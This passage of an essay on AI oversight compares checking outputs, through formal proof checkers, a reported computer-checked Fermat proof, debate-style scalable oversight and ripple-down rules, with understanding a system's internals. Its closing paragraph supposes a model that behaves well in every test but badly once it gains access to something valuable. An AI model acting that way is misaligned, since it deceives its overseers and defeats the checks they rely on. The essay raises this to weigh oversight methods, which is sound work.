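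In *Prediction*, by contrast, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. He doesn't mind if the AI often writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so they can trust the result without trusting the AI.

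Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. Nobody has to read it to trust the result, because the checker has accepted the proof and any mathematician can understand the theorem's one-line statement.

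Some researchers expect a similar approach to work without formal proofs. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems break a complicated disagreement into simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. It argues that oversight will come to depend less on how closely the judge looks and more on how well people design the procedure.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable case because mathematicians agree on its exact meaning. R1's diagrams for incomplete orders were also correct by the standard its testers used, but it took someone who knew the factory to see that they were useless there.

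Ripple-down rules are the best evidence from expert systems that people can oversee a system by checking its output, even if they don't fully understand it. Pathologists kept correcting rule bases with thousands of rules. They needed to know pathology, but not how the whole tree of rules worked, because the program's errors appeared as wrong comments that they could recognise before the reports went out.

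The two sides are partly talking about different things. People can often rely on checks instead of understanding the system, but they still need to understand the task, because someone has to decide what counts as a right answer. The harder disagreement is about failures that don't show in the output until they do harm. A model might behave well in every test and badly once it has access to something valuable. Checking its outputs could miss this, which is the strongest reason to study its internals. But the methods available in 2026 mainly find patterns that researchers already know to look for.
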